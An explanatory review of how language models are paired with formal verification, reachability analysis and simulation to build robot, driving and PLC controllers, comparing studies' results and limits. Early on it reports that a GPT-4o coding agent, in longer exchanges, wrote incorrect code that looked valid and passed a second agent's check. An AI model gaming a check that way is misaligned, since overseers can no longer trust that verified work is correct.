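In this approach, the language model describes the problem and the Dionysos software computes the controller. The 2025 study used 20 environments, each described in three different wordings. When GPT-4o planned the movement itself, it solved 7 of the 60 cases. When it instead wrote the boundaries, obstacles and targets as code for Dionysos, 34 cases were correct. Adding a second GPT-4o agent to compare the code with the description raised this to 39 and blocked most of the remaining errors. Bayat and colleagues limited the exchange between the agents to two rounds because, in longer exchanges, the first agent sometimes began to write incorrect code that looked valid and passed the check.

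A sound abstraction can't correct a wrong description of the obstacles. The follow-up study, *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026), measures this problem. Users state requirements in English, and a language model translates them into LTL. A program converts the formula back into English, and the user must confirm it before Dionysos searches for a controller.

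Claude Opus 4.7 correctly translated 48.37% of the requirements for a wheeled robot among coloured regions into formulas. Dionysos found a controller that works from at least one starting state for 97.27% of the correct translations that the software supports. All of these controllers satisfied their specifications. The theory predicts this, because the method constructs each controller to satisfy its formula and the vehicle was itself a mathematical model. Even if the software supported every correct translation, only about 47% of the original requirements (0.4837 × 0.9727) would have led to a correct controller. In this experiment, far more requirements failed at the translation stage than in the search for a controller.

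### Reachable sets computed from data

Engineers don't always have reliable equations for how a robot moves. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded movements instead. GPT-4o receives the robot's position, its distance sensor readings and the goal, and proposes forward and turning speeds for the next few steps. Before the robot moves, a safety program computes, for each step, a set that should contain every state the robot could be in. These sets are again over-approximations, but they cover one short plan instead of the whole environment.

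The program starts with a small set around the robot's current state. For each planned step, it fits a linear approximation to the recorded data and uses it to predict the next set. It then enlarges this set to allow for three kinds of error:

- random disturbances, which must stay within a known range
- the largest differences between the linear approximation and the recorded movements
- behaviour between the recorded data points

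For the third allowance, the program extends the set by Lδ/2 in both directions in each dimension. The Lipschitz constant L limits how much a small change in the state or input can change the next state. The covering radius δ limits how far any possible state and input can be from the nearest recorded pair.

If any of the sets touches an obstacle, the program adjusts the planned speeds and checks again. If this fails, the robot follows its previous safe plan, which ends with the robot stopped. Hafez and colleagues prove by induction that the robot never collides. The robot starts in a safe state, and in each cycle it either receives a new plan that passes the check or continues with the old one. The proof covers any plan GPT-4o might propose, but doesn't show that the robot will reach its goal.

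The theorem depends on conditions that the robot can't fully check. Obstacles must stay still, the robot must detect all of them immediately, and it must be able to brake within a known number of steps. The recorded data must also give a valid upper limit for L. Hafez and colleagues estimate L from the data and assume they have enough, but a finite recording may miss the situation in which the robot responds most sharply, which would make the estimate too low. They recorded 600 steps in an empty environment. If the robot later drives onto a slippery floor, the sets may no longer contain its actual position.

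The sensing condition is also hard to meet. The simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, has a lidar that measures distance every five degrees. At two metres, neighbouring beams are about 17 centimetres apart, so a chair leg could stand between them undetected. If the safety program takes its obstacles from these readings, it can prove that a plan avoids every detected obstacle even if the plan drives the robot into the chair.

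Hafez and colleagues report no collisions in simulation with three or five obstacles and plans of three, five or ten steps. The safety computation took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, while GPT-4o could supply at most 1.5 plans per second. They also tested the method on a JetRacer, a small physical car, which reached its goal in a laboratory without hitting the boxes in its way. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked the car's position and orientation, so the test didn't rely on the car's own sensors to measure them. The test shows that the method can work on hardware, but the paper doesn't report the number of runs, so readers can't estimate a failure rate from it.

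### From simulated images to real ones

Yang and colleagues make a different argument for transferring their driving controllers to real cars. The controllers base their decisions only on visual observations, so the paper argues that they will behave consistently in simulation and reality if a vision model performs equally well on simulated and real images. It concludes that controllers that satisfy the critical rules in simulation will then satisfy them in reality "with the same degree of formal guarantee".

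To test the premise, they ran Grounded SAM, an object detection model, on images from the CARLA simulator and on real driving images from the NuImages dataset. They grouped the detections by the model's confidence and, at each confidence level, compared its accuracy between the two sets of images for cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. They judged the accuracies to be approximately equal and concluded that the controllers could transfer directly. They don't report testing any of the controllers on a real car.

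A car can behave differently in the simulator and in real traffic even if its detector is equally accurate in both, because the pattern of errors also matters. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian in 90% of images in both settings, and the car stops if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least one of ten images. If the misses in the simulator are independent, the car fails to stop with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. In real traffic, the detector might instead miss one pedestrian in ten in every image, for instance those in dark clothes at night. Its accuracy per image would still be 90%, but the car would fail to stop for one pedestrian in ten.

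Accuracy at a given confidence level can also leave out the most dangerous errors. If it measures the share of reported detections that are correct, it omits any pedestrian the model never detects, because that pedestrian has no confidence score.

The argument also compares the wrong systems. In the CARLA runs, the controllers received their propositions from the simulator, not from Grounded SAM. Equal detection accuracy could at best suggest that a real car would behave like a simulated car that used Grounded SAM, and Yang and colleagues don't report running that simulation. The two cars could still differ in braking, tyre grip and the behaviour of surrounding traffic, which a comparison of still images doesn't measure. The simulator results are also percentages of traces, so they provide no formal guarantee that could transfer to a real car.

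Repeating simulated tests with a real car is more direct. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues searched a simulator for scenarios in which an autonomous car behaved unsafely, then recreated selected ones at a test track. Some of the simulated failures recurred on the track, but others didn't. A simulator can therefore be useful for choosing track tests even when its individual results are unreliable. For a safety claim, missing a real failure is a more serious error than predicting one that doesn't occur. Track tests can reveal missed failures only if they include scenarios that the car passed in simulation.

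The same question now arises for learned world models, which generate video of what a robot would do instead of computing its movement from physical laws. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, uses the term "outcome preservation" to mean that a generated run succeeds or fails as the real run would. Without it, the video can show a robot completing a task that the real robot would have failed.

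The survey describes two ways people judge such videos. In VeoEval, a person decides whether each generated run succeeded. In GigaWorld-1, people rate long runs on a four-level scale that combines task success with video fidelity, and a vision-language model then learns to reproduce their ratings. People can recognise an object that vanishes or passes through a table, but they are less likely to notice slightly too much friction between a gripper and a cup. Only real runs from the same starting conditions can reveal that kind of error.

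### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

The limits of such models are also central to a wider dispute about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees based on a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. ARIA, a British public research agency, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop tools for this approach. ARIA projects supported Alessandro Abate, a co-author of both symbolic-control studies.

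Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof applies to symbols, not physical objects. He argued that we can expect at most a guarantee about a rough approximation of a system's behaviour over a short period. Better proof tools wouldn't solve this problem, because the hard part is modelling the world and measuring its current state. For example, more computing power would not have enabled NuSMV to detect that the traffic light in the driving study ran backwards.

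Supporters of the approach accept that the guarantees are relative to a model, but argue that an inexact model can still be useful if it is conservative and includes its own uncertainty. For example, the reachable sets that Hafez and colleagues compute give a region that the robot shouldn't leave, rather than a prediction of where it will be, and the region grows with the uncertainty in the data.

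This example also partly answers the objection about short periods. Each proof covers only a few steps, but every accepted plan ends with the robot stationary, and a stationary robot among stationary obstacles remains safe. Together, the short proofs therefore guarantee safety indefinitely. This reasoning is harder to apply when stopping is dangerous, as for a car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight. Engineers then need another fallback and a model good enough to prove that the fallback is safe.

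For some of the harms that concern AI safety researchers, neither a fallback nor an adequate model is available. Nobody has a model of the human body good enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless, or a model of society good enough to prove that a piece of advice is. A sufficiently conservative model would have to allow almost any outcome, so the verifier would reject nearly every action. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger here than for a small robot avoiding boxes.

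Wan and colleagues describe the same limit for robots. They say formal methods can give strong guarantees, but only when the criteria, the state estimates and the assumptions about movement accurately represent the task. A program can test some of these conditions while the robot works. After each step, it can compare the robot's measured position with the set of positions computed for that step. If the measured position lies outside the set, either the measurement or one of the assumptions behind the proof is wrong, and the program can stop the robot before the next step.

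## Where both kinds of check were made, did they agree?

Yang and colleagues verified driving controllers against 15 rules in the abstract model and tested the first five in the CARLA simulator. They conclude that the simulator gives feedback "consistent with formal verification" and can replace it when no abstract model is available. Their evidence is two charts that both show improvement after they trained the language model further.

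### Two charts that rise together

Yang and colleagues used about 3,000 pairs of answers to driving tasks to train the language model to prefer the answer in each pair whose controller satisfied more rules in the abstract model. They saved a copy of the language model every 20 epochs (passes through the training data), asked each copy for controllers, and counted the rules that each controller satisfied. The count rose over 200 epochs, on tasks both inside and outside the training set. According to the paper's abstract, the share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to 90%, which is an average of nine of the 15 rules before training and between 13 and 14 afterwards.

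In CARLA, the percentage of traces that satisfied a rule rose after training for all five rules, but the bar chart has no printed values, so the paper doesn't give the size of each rise. Yang and colleagues' conference slides show "60% → 90%" next to both this chart and the model checker's, and their poster captions describe both charts as showing the number of specifications satisfied. In the paper, the CARLA chart shows percentages of traces instead, so the 60% and 90% figures probably come from the model checker.

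The rise in the CARLA percentages is some evidence for the method, because training used only results from the abstract model. That training could have taught the language model to exploit gaps in the abstract model without improving its driving in the simulator. But the two checks share formulas and vocabulary, and a car that never moved would satisfy all five CARLA rules. A general shift towards stopping could therefore have raised every percentage.

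Neither chart follows individual controllers. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers check ten controllers from before training and ten from after it against a single rule. Before training, six controllers pass the model checker and six never break the rule in CARLA. After training, nine pass each check. Both rates rise from 60% to 90%, but the failures could all belong to different controllers:

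| | Never breaks the rule in CARLA | Breaks the rule in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the model checker | 10 | 5 |
| Fails the model checker | 5 | 0 |

Here, all five controllers that break the rule in CARLA had passed the model checker. Both charts would still rise.

A table like this for each rule, filled in with results from real controllers, would test the claim directly. If a controller fails only the model checker, the result may be a false alarm, or the failure may be too rare to appear in the CARLA runs. A controller that passes a safety rule in the abstract model but breaks it in CARLA is more informative, because even one such case shows an error in the abstract model, the labels or the translation. Three of the five CARLA rules are safety rules, so the study could have looked for such cases. It would also need to record how often each rule's condition arose.

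The CARLA percentages can't be used to fill in this table because they pool the traces of several controllers. If 80% of traces satisfy a rule, one controller in five may break it on every run, or every controller may break it on one run in five. Up to four fifths of the controllers could pass a sound model check of a safety rule in the first case, but none could in the second.

Yang and colleagues also didn't use CARLA to test an important rule, the one against turning with a car coming from the left. The trained left-turn controller satisfied that rule only vacuously in the abstract model. They did test a rule about oncoming cars, but it allows a left turn in front of an oncoming car if the arrow is green.

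For training, agreement about which answer in a pair is better matters more than agreement about individual controllers. If CARLA is to replace the model checker, the two should rank the answers the same way in most of the 3,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues could have measured this by taking a sample of pairs and running both controllers from each pair in CARLA. They don't report doing this, or training a language model on CARLA's results.

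In their later work on robot programs, Yang and colleagues report results for each specification separately. After they trained a language model on about 100 plans that had passed every specification, the probability of satisfying each specification rose to nearly 100%. The comparison would be much clearer with figures like these from both checks for the same driving controllers. Goyal and colleagues recorded each run of their CARLA tests, but they never put the neural networks they tested through the model checker.

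### A program in a loop with its plant

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison for industrial controllers in *PLCWorld*. They connected Structured Text programs written by language models to a simulated plant, the engineering term for the machinery and the workpieces it handles.

In each scan, the program reads its inputs X and computes its outputs Y. The plant then responds to those outputs, and its new state P determines what the sensors report at the next scan. Kim and colleagues write this as

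(Cₜ₊₁, Yₜ) = Exec(Cₜ, Xₜ; Δt)

Pₜ₊₁ = F(Pₜ, Yₜ, θₜ, Δt)

Xₜ₊₁ = H(Pₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

where C is the program's memory, Δt the length of a scan, and θ the external conditions, such as when an operator presses the start button. F describes how the plant changes and H describes what the sensors report. In the product automaton of the driving study, the car's actions had no effect on the environment. Here, a mistake in one scan changes what the program faces in the next.

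Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a gripper that must pick up a workpiece. The program commands the gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then commands the lift. In one of their tasks, closing takes 0.10 to 0.20 seconds. A program that waited 0.15 seconds would work with a fast gripper, but with a slow one the lift would rise without the workpiece. The commands come in the right order either way, so a rule that the program must command "close" before "lift" can't detect the fault, but a rule that the lift may start only while the sensor reports "holding" can.

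The benchmark has 100 tasks, half about moving equipment and half about handling material. Kim and colleagues derived them from control patterns in 2,201 industrial files. An easy task involves a single function, such as gripping a product. A medium task requires several functions of one job to work together, and a hard task has independent jobs that share equipment or space. Most tasks have several operating conditions, which vary the starting state, the response times or the external inputs within limits that the language model has seen. This gives 473 task-condition pairs.

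Each pair receives two verdicts, one on task completion and one on safety. The program completes the task if the plant reaches the required state by the deadline, with all the required events in an allowed order. It violates safety if it breaks a constraint at any time, for instance by moving an arm into a forbidden area. A program can do both in the same run.

### Results in the plant

Six language models each wrote three programs per task, with no tools and no chance to revise, for a total of 1,419 runs per model. The table shows percentages for both kinds of task combined. The violation rate covers all difficulty levels but counts only runs that started, because a program the simulator can't run fails its task without moving anything.

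| Language model | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0 | 24.5 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5 | 13.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9 | 19.2 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1 | 3.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.5 | 1.2 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 0.0 | 26.5 |

GPT-5.5's programs violated safety requirements much more often on hard tasks. They did so in 65.12% of the hard runs about moving equipment and 32.24% of those about handling material, compared with at most 7.05% in any easier group. Completing the task didn't guarantee safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs completed it in 758 runs, 71 of which included a violation.

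When Kim and colleagues doubled the deadline without changing the programs, no language model's completion rate rose by more than 1.34 percentage points, so most of the failed programs were not simply slow. Many were presumably stuck waiting for something that would never happen, or had reached a state from which they couldn't finish.

Kim and colleagues also tested four workflows that check a program and send any errors back to the language model: LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC. All four used GPT-5.5 and produced one program per task. Their results are compared with one of GPT-5.5's three direct attempts.

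| Method | Runs that completed the task (%) | Difference from direct, in percentage points (95% interval) | Runs with a safety violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct GPT-5.5 | 61.10 | | 19.2 |
| AutoPLC | 63.00 | +1.90 (−6.29 to 10.35) | 15.6 |
| LLM4PLC | 57.93 | −3.17 (−11.30 to 5.21) | 19.4 |
| SemaPLC | 55.39 | −5.71 (−13.93 to 2.24) | 19.1 |
| Agents4PLC | 52.85 | −8.25 (−17.65 to 1.26) | 18.0 |

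None of the workflows consistently improved on direct generation. Agents4PLC and SemaPLC did worse than the average of all three direct attempts, by more than the statistical uncertainty. AutoPLC completed more runs than direct generation in hard material-handling tasks (31.15% against 28.69%) but fewer in hard tasks about moving equipment (12.50% against 22.92%). The workflows also used more tokens. On a sample of 18 tasks, the median run used about 11,500 tokens with direct generation and 524,000 with SemaPLC.

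One reason may be that checking often didn't change the program. In the same sample, LLM4PLC revised its first program in only five tasks and AutoPLC in only two. Kim and colleagues also adapted the workflows. They rebuilt Agents4PLC from its paper because the published code was incomplete, and ran LLM4PLC without the human feedback in its design. The results therefore don't show how the original systems would perform with their own tools and users.

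The study's main measure is the "Execution Gap", the share of runs that fail the task or violate a safety constraint among programs that passed an earlier check. For direct GPT-5.5 it is 37.33%. The earlier check parses the program and looks for the required structure, the declared inputs and outputs, and constructs that the simulator supports. This is not formal verification, so the measure shows that a well-formed program with the right connections often fails in the plant, but it is not evidence about programs that have passed a model checker.

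### Programs that passed or failed a formal check

An appendix to the study compares the plant results with each workflow's own verdicts. Agents4PLC is the most useful case because its model checker, nuXmv, examines a translation of the program itself. A language model writes the properties from the task description without seeing the code, and nuXmv has 120 seconds to check them all.

| Result of Agents4PLC's own check | Programs | Runs that completed the task | Runs with a safety violation |
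|---|---|---|---|
| Properties verified | 11 | 37 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Property violated | 14 | 49 of 53 | 0 of 53 |
| Vacuous result | 6 | 16 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Check timed out | 69 | 148 of 354 | 85 of 354 |

In a small sample, verified programs completed the task in 92.5% of their runs, and so did programs that had failed the check. The two groups contain different tasks, as Kim and colleagues point out, so the equal rates don't prove that the check is uninformative.

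Some of the failed checks may be false alarms. Agents4PLC includes no model of the plant and lets every input take any value at any scan. Like a fully connected model, it can therefore reject a correct program because of sensor readings that the machinery would never produce. The language model may also have written properties that the task doesn't require.

Only one verified program failed. It failed under all three of its task's conditions because it misread a sensor, and the properties it was checked against contained the same mistake. The other ten verified programs completed their tasks under every condition, but these tasks were probably easier than most. The 25 tasks whose check ended in "verified" or "violated" averaged 3.7 conditions, close to the average of 3.5 for easy tasks and well below the 5.7 for hard ones.

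The main weakness was that the model checker usually ran out of time. All 85 of Agents4PLC's runs with a safety violation came from programs whose check never finished. LLM4PLC's model checker timed out on 63 tasks and stopped with an error on another 23, and all 91 of its runs with a violation came from those programs. When the time limit was raised from 120 to 300 seconds, the model checker refuted two of the 63 models and timed out again on the other 61, although it had already found a false property in 15 of these.

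LLM4PLC's formal verdict is also harder to interpret, because nuXmv checks a separate model of the plan, written by the language model, rather than a translation of the final program. nuXmv accepted only one plan, and the program for that plan succeeded in all three runs. On another 12 tasks, LLM4PLC ran out of repair attempts without passing the formal check, but its programs still completed the task in 42 of 43 runs.

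The other two workflows don't use a model checker here. SemaPLC compiles the program and runs tests on it. The 89 programs that passed completed the task in 242 of 414 runs, and 81 of the runs had a violation. AutoPLC's programs compiled for 94 tasks, and they completed the task in 289 of 452 runs.

### Pass rates before the program meets a plant

Developers of PLC generators usually report how many programs pass the developers' own checks. With LLM4PLC (2024), Fakih and colleagues raised the success rate of generated code from 47% to 72% by adding a syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) cites this gain as evidence that automated verification helps. It may well help on those measures, but repairing a program until the tools accept it will raise any score based on those tools, even if the program works no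 better in a plant. The starting point also matters, because GPT-5.5 makes fewer errors that a compiler can find than the language models of 2024 did.

Agents4PLC came with a benchmark of 117 tasks that checks programs against formal properties. Tu and colleagues also use this benchmark to evaluate SemaPLC. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapted 90 tasks from Agents4PLC and added 211 from other sources. Its evaluator instead gives the generated program and the task's hidden reference program the same inputs and compares every output after every scan.

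Eight language models, tested with four generation methods, produced 9,632 results. Of these, 83.99% compiled but 72.07% matched the reference throughout. The gap between these two rates was larger for longer programs. With direct generation, the gap was 3.67 percentage points for references of at most 20 lines and 24.07 points for those of more than 80.

One of the programs that failed was GPT-4o's four-bit shift register, which should move each bit one place along and put a new bit in the first place. The program copied the new bit into the first place before it had moved the old one, so the new value spread through all four places in a single scan. When the register held 1111 and the new bit was 0, the output was 0000 instead of 0111. Two scans later, a reset cleared the register and the outputs matched the expected ones until the end of the test, so a test that checked only the final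 outputs would have passed this program.

Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens by rechecking 157 programs that had failed the full comparison, this time looking at fewer scans. Checking only the last scan missed 98 of the failures. Checking every fifth scan missed 34, or between 19 and 44 depending on which scan the count started from. In the same way, a simulator test that samples coarsely could miss a real fault that a model checker has found, making the two checks appear to disagree.

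Feedback did help in this study. Chen and colleagues' method, CycleGen, writes several versions of a program, repairs compilation errors and selects one version using tests that a language model wrote in advance. It raised the share of programs that matched the reference from 74.63% to 83.31%. The tasks are much smaller than those of Kim and colleagues, with a median of two inputs and two outputs, while Kim and colleagues' hard tasks about moving equipment average 128 inputs and outputs. The gain may therefore not extend to programs that coordinate several machines.

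The inputs in these tests also follow a fixed script. A sensor that reports "holding" at scan 20 will do so even if the program never closed the gripper, so the test can't detect when a program is waiting for a signal that its own actions have prevented. The comparison can also reject a program that does the job slightly differently, because it requires identical outputs at every scan. Kim and colleagues accept any program that achieves the required result. They wrote 72 alternative solutions to confirm this, and all passed.

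### Limits of the simulated plant

The simulated plant in Kim and colleagues' study represents positions, response times and which device holds which workpiece, but it doesn't compute contact forces or deformation. Once the gripper has closed with a workpiece in the right place, it holds the workpiece. A real gripper might close on a greasy part and drop it halfway up. A program that checks the sensor once before lifting could pass every test in the simulator and still drop parts in the factory.

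Kim and colleagues had four practitioners review every task description in the benchmark, which led to changes in 18 of them. The reference programs succeeded in all 473 pairs without a violation, and each of 542 deliberately faulty programs triggered the rule it was designed to break. The researchers also ran generated programs on a second, independent implementation of Structured Text, and the verdicts matched in all 5,570 runs they could compare.

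These checks show that the simulator and its judgments fit the task descriptions, but not that the plant behaves like real equipment. Both implementations of Structured Text used the same plant model, and Kim and colleagues haven't compared it with measurements from physical machines. In this respect, the plant is closer to a detailed abstract model than to CARLA. Its designers chose which events could happen, and if they left out a way for a machine to fail, no program in the study had to handle that failure.

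## Where do the specifications come from, and how independent are they of the controller?

Checking a controller against its specifications can reveal a misunderstanding only if the two differ. Suppose a sentence in a task description misleads one reader in ten. If different readers write the controller and the specifications, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in one case in a hundred, and perhaps in different ways. If one reader writes both and repeats the misreading, a tenth of the controllers will contain a mistake that the check can't detect.

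### Waiting for a receipt

Kim and colleagues traced such a mistake in the one program that passed Agents4PLC's formal check but failed in their simulated plant. A gripper holds a workpiece and must release it onto a receiver. In the plant, the input X22 becomes true only after the release, to signal that the receiver has received the workpiece. The program took X22 to mean that the receiver was ready, and waited for it before opening the gripper. The gripper therefore stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under each of the task's three conditions.

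Two of the properties contained the same misreading. One required X22 to be true whenever the program commanded the gripper to open before the task was complete. The faulty program satisfies this property, but a correct program violates it because it has to open the gripper while X22 is still false. Changing a correct program to satisfy the property would therefore have introduced the fault.

The model checker had no plant model, so X22 could be true while the gripper still held the workpiece. A plant model in which X22 stays false until the release would have exposed the problem, if the properties also required the gripper to open eventually. But if the same language model had written the plant model, it might have made X22 true as soon as the receiver was in place, and the program would have passed again.

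GPT-5.5 wrote the properties without seeing the program, but this didn't help in this case because GPT-5.5 had also written the program from the same task description. Kim and colleagues present the case as one way a verified program can fail and don't estimate how often this happens.

### Rules written by people

The driving study separates the specifications from the controller more clearly. Llama 2 wrote the steps, and Yang and colleagues supplied the 15 rules. They say such rules can come from a task's designer or from existing rule books, but they don't link any of the 15 to a passage in a traffic code.

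The rules and the controllers are still connected in two ways. They share a vocabulary that has no proposition for a cyclist, so neither can include one. The rules also determine which answers the language model is trained to prefer, so a faulty rule can lead to faults in later controllers.

Yang and colleagues cite the rulebooks that nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, developed for its vehicles as an example of an independent source. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues designed them for situations in which a car can't obey every rule (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019). For example, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop may have to cross a double line to avoid it. If the rules against hitting the obstacle and crossing the line can only be satisfied or violated, every possible manoeuvre violates one of them.

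A rulebook instead gives each run a score for how badly it breaks each rule, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the time the car spends above the limit. The rulebook also ranks the rules, although it may leave some pairs unranked. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that y breaks more badly than x does. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the double line, so the car crosses the line to avoid a collision.

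The ranking can determine which vehicle the car hits. In one planning test, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres away, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving towards it at 1 metre per second. It can't brake hard enough to avoid a collision. If all collisions count equally, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, where the car has more room to slow down. If collisions that are the car's fault rank as worse than those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way.

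Logic can't determine which ranking of the rules is right. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set in national and global regulations after public debate, not by engineers. If a company both ranked the rules and built the planner, it could put its own liability first in both, and the planner would still pass the check. Regulators would have many rules to write. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, while nuTonomy's production code used about 15.

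### Rules translated from a person's text

Most people who know what a system should do can't write it in temporal logic. A language model can translate their text, but ordinary sentences often have several plausible translations. *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024) gives the example "signal READY holds", which could mean that READY is true now, at the next step or always. These choices multiply in a longer text. For one component of a protocol that lets parts of a chip exchange data, GPT-4 produced more than 100,000 different formulas.

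Mendoza and colleagues point out that checking a complete formula can be as hard as writing it. Their tool, SynthTL, has a language model divide the text into short phrases and translate each one. A person approves or corrects the pieces, and a program assembles them. For another component of the protocol, the person checked 96 pieces, corrected 18 formulas and changed 11 of the divisions. The corrected formulas averaged 3% of the size of the complete formula.

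The rules are not fully independent of the design. If the person accepts several readings of a phrase, SynthTL searches for a combination that the chip design satisfies. Suppose the text means that READY must always be true, but a faulty design makes it true only at the first step. If the person has accepted "true now" as a possible reading, SynthTL can select it because the faulty design satisfies it, and the fault goes unnoticed. The person can prevent this by rejecting that reading at the start, but only if they notice the ambiguity.

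### Rules from a second language model

Farm workers who want a robot to sow seeds are unlikely to approve formulas piece by piece. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) uses more language models instead of a person. One instance of Claude Sonnet 4 turns the user's request into a plan. A second instance, which doesn't see the plan, turns the same request into an LTL formula. Both receive the field's boundaries and other background information.

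The two instances must agree on the number of tasks in the mission, but they exchange nothing else, because the researchers found that further communication biased them. A program then generates example runs that the formula permits, and GPT-5 judges whether these match the request. If they don't, the second instance rewrites the formula. Once GPT-5 approves, the model checker SPIN tests the plan against the formula, and the first instance rewrites the plan if it fails. If GPT-5 approves a wrong formula, the first instance may therefore be made to rewrite a correct plan.

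Zuzuárregui and Carpin tested 14 missions five times each, with up to ten retries per mission. Five missions had explicit wording (such as "less than 30°C"), five had implicit wording (such as "low") and four came from farmers. A trial succeeded if the language models agreed, SPIN verified the plan and the plan matched the user's intent. A conflict meant that GPT-5 rejected the formula's runs or SPIN rejected the plan.

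| Missions | Successful trials | Conflicts | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit wording | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Implicit wording | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| From farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The overall success rate was 90%, and the system resolved 10 of its 16 conflicts. One useful conflict arose from a request for two CO₂ readings of two neighbouring trees, which could mean one reading of each tree or two. GPT-5 rejected the formula's interpretation, and the second instance corrected it. The six unresolved conflicts can account for at most six of the seven failed trials. The paper doesn't explain the other failure, so it's unclear whether a wrong plan passed.

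These formulas nearly duplicate the plan. In one mission, the robot goes to the northernmost tree and takes its temperature, then takes a CO₂ reading if the temperature is below 30°C or a thermal picture otherwise. The formula lists the same steps in the same order, joined by the "next" operator. SPIN therefore compares two interpretations of the same request, so it can find a step where they differ but not a danger that both omit.

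One farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field of about 285 by 275 feet, which would take the robot outside the field. The language models had received the field's dimensions, but the only 300-foot mission in the published results succeeded in all five trials without a conflict. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need constraints that apply to every mission.

The system restricts its formulas to "co-safe" LTL, which excludes "always" so that a finite run is enough to show that a formula is satisfied. This restriction would still allow "stay inside the field until the mission ends", but nothing prompts the second instance to add that constraint when the farmer hasn't asked for it. A person could write the constraint once and use it for every request.

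Both instances also use the same language model, so they may misread a request in the same way. Rerunning the missions with a different model writing the formulas would show how much this matters, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

### One language model for the plan and the goal

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had the same language model write both a NuSMV model of each plan and the specification, a formula requiring that the plan eventually reach the goal. The language model, either GPT-4o or GPT-5, read the problem and its plan before writing both. The plans came from PlanBench, a benchmark that also supplies the correct verdict on each one. For comparison, both language models also judged the plans directly, without NuSMV.

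| Method | No verdict (%) | Verdicts that were correct (%) | Accepted plans that were valid (%) | Valid plans that were accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.87 | 95.89 | 99.44 | 93.34 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0 | 99.59 | 99.65 | 99.65 |
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.61 | 52.06 | 59.19 | 45.54 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 80.37 | 97.00 | 67.99 |

The last three columns leave out plans for which the language model's files produced no verdict. If those plans count as errors, accuracy with NuSMV falls to about 89% for GPT-5 and 34% for GPT-4o. Formal verification therefore made both language models less accurate, and GPT-5 took about three times as long with it.

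Ramani and colleagues still see value in the method because a direct judgement carries no formal guarantee. But the method's guarantee covers only the model that GPT-5 wrote, and they found that some models passed without fully reflecting the plan's intent. In this kind of model, an action's preconditions become conditions on a transition. If GPT-5 leaves one out, a plan that ignores it can still reach the goal in the model.

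Such errors rarely led GPT-5 to accept an invalid plan in this test. Fewer than one in a hundred of the plans it accepted were invalid, and most of its wrong verdicts were rejections of valid plans. The requirement was hard to misread, because every formula had the form "eventually the goal" and the problem stated the goal. The researchers could count the errors only because PlanBench supplied independent answers, which someone checking a new plan wouldn't have.

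### Catching errors in translation

A syntax check is the simplest defence, but it cannot catch a well-formed formula that has the wrong meaning. Many of the retries in the farming study came from unmatched parentheses, and the language models corrected every syntax error within the retry limit.

Back-translation turns the formula back into English so that someone can compare it with the original request. In the symbolic-control study by Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, a program translates the formula and the user confirms the result. If a language model does the translation, it may infer the intended meaning from names such as "stop" and miss a misplaced operator. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) presents AutoSafeLTL, which is designed for software-controlled physical systems in general and was tested on navigation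 tasks. AutoSafeLTL uses GPT-4 to translate a formula into English and then back into LTL. This refines the formula, but no person compares the English with the request.

AutoSafeLTL then uses language inclusion to test whether every run that the formula permits also satisfies a fixed safety rule. For example, "eventually go" fails against "never go on red" because it permits a run in which the car goes on red. Adding "and never go on red" fixes this. If the test fails, one language model explains the counterexample and another revises the formula.

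An inclusion check tests the formula against a rule that the translator didn't write, but passing doesn't show that the formula expresses the user's request. A contradictory formula such as "go and do not go" permits no runs, so it passes against every rule.

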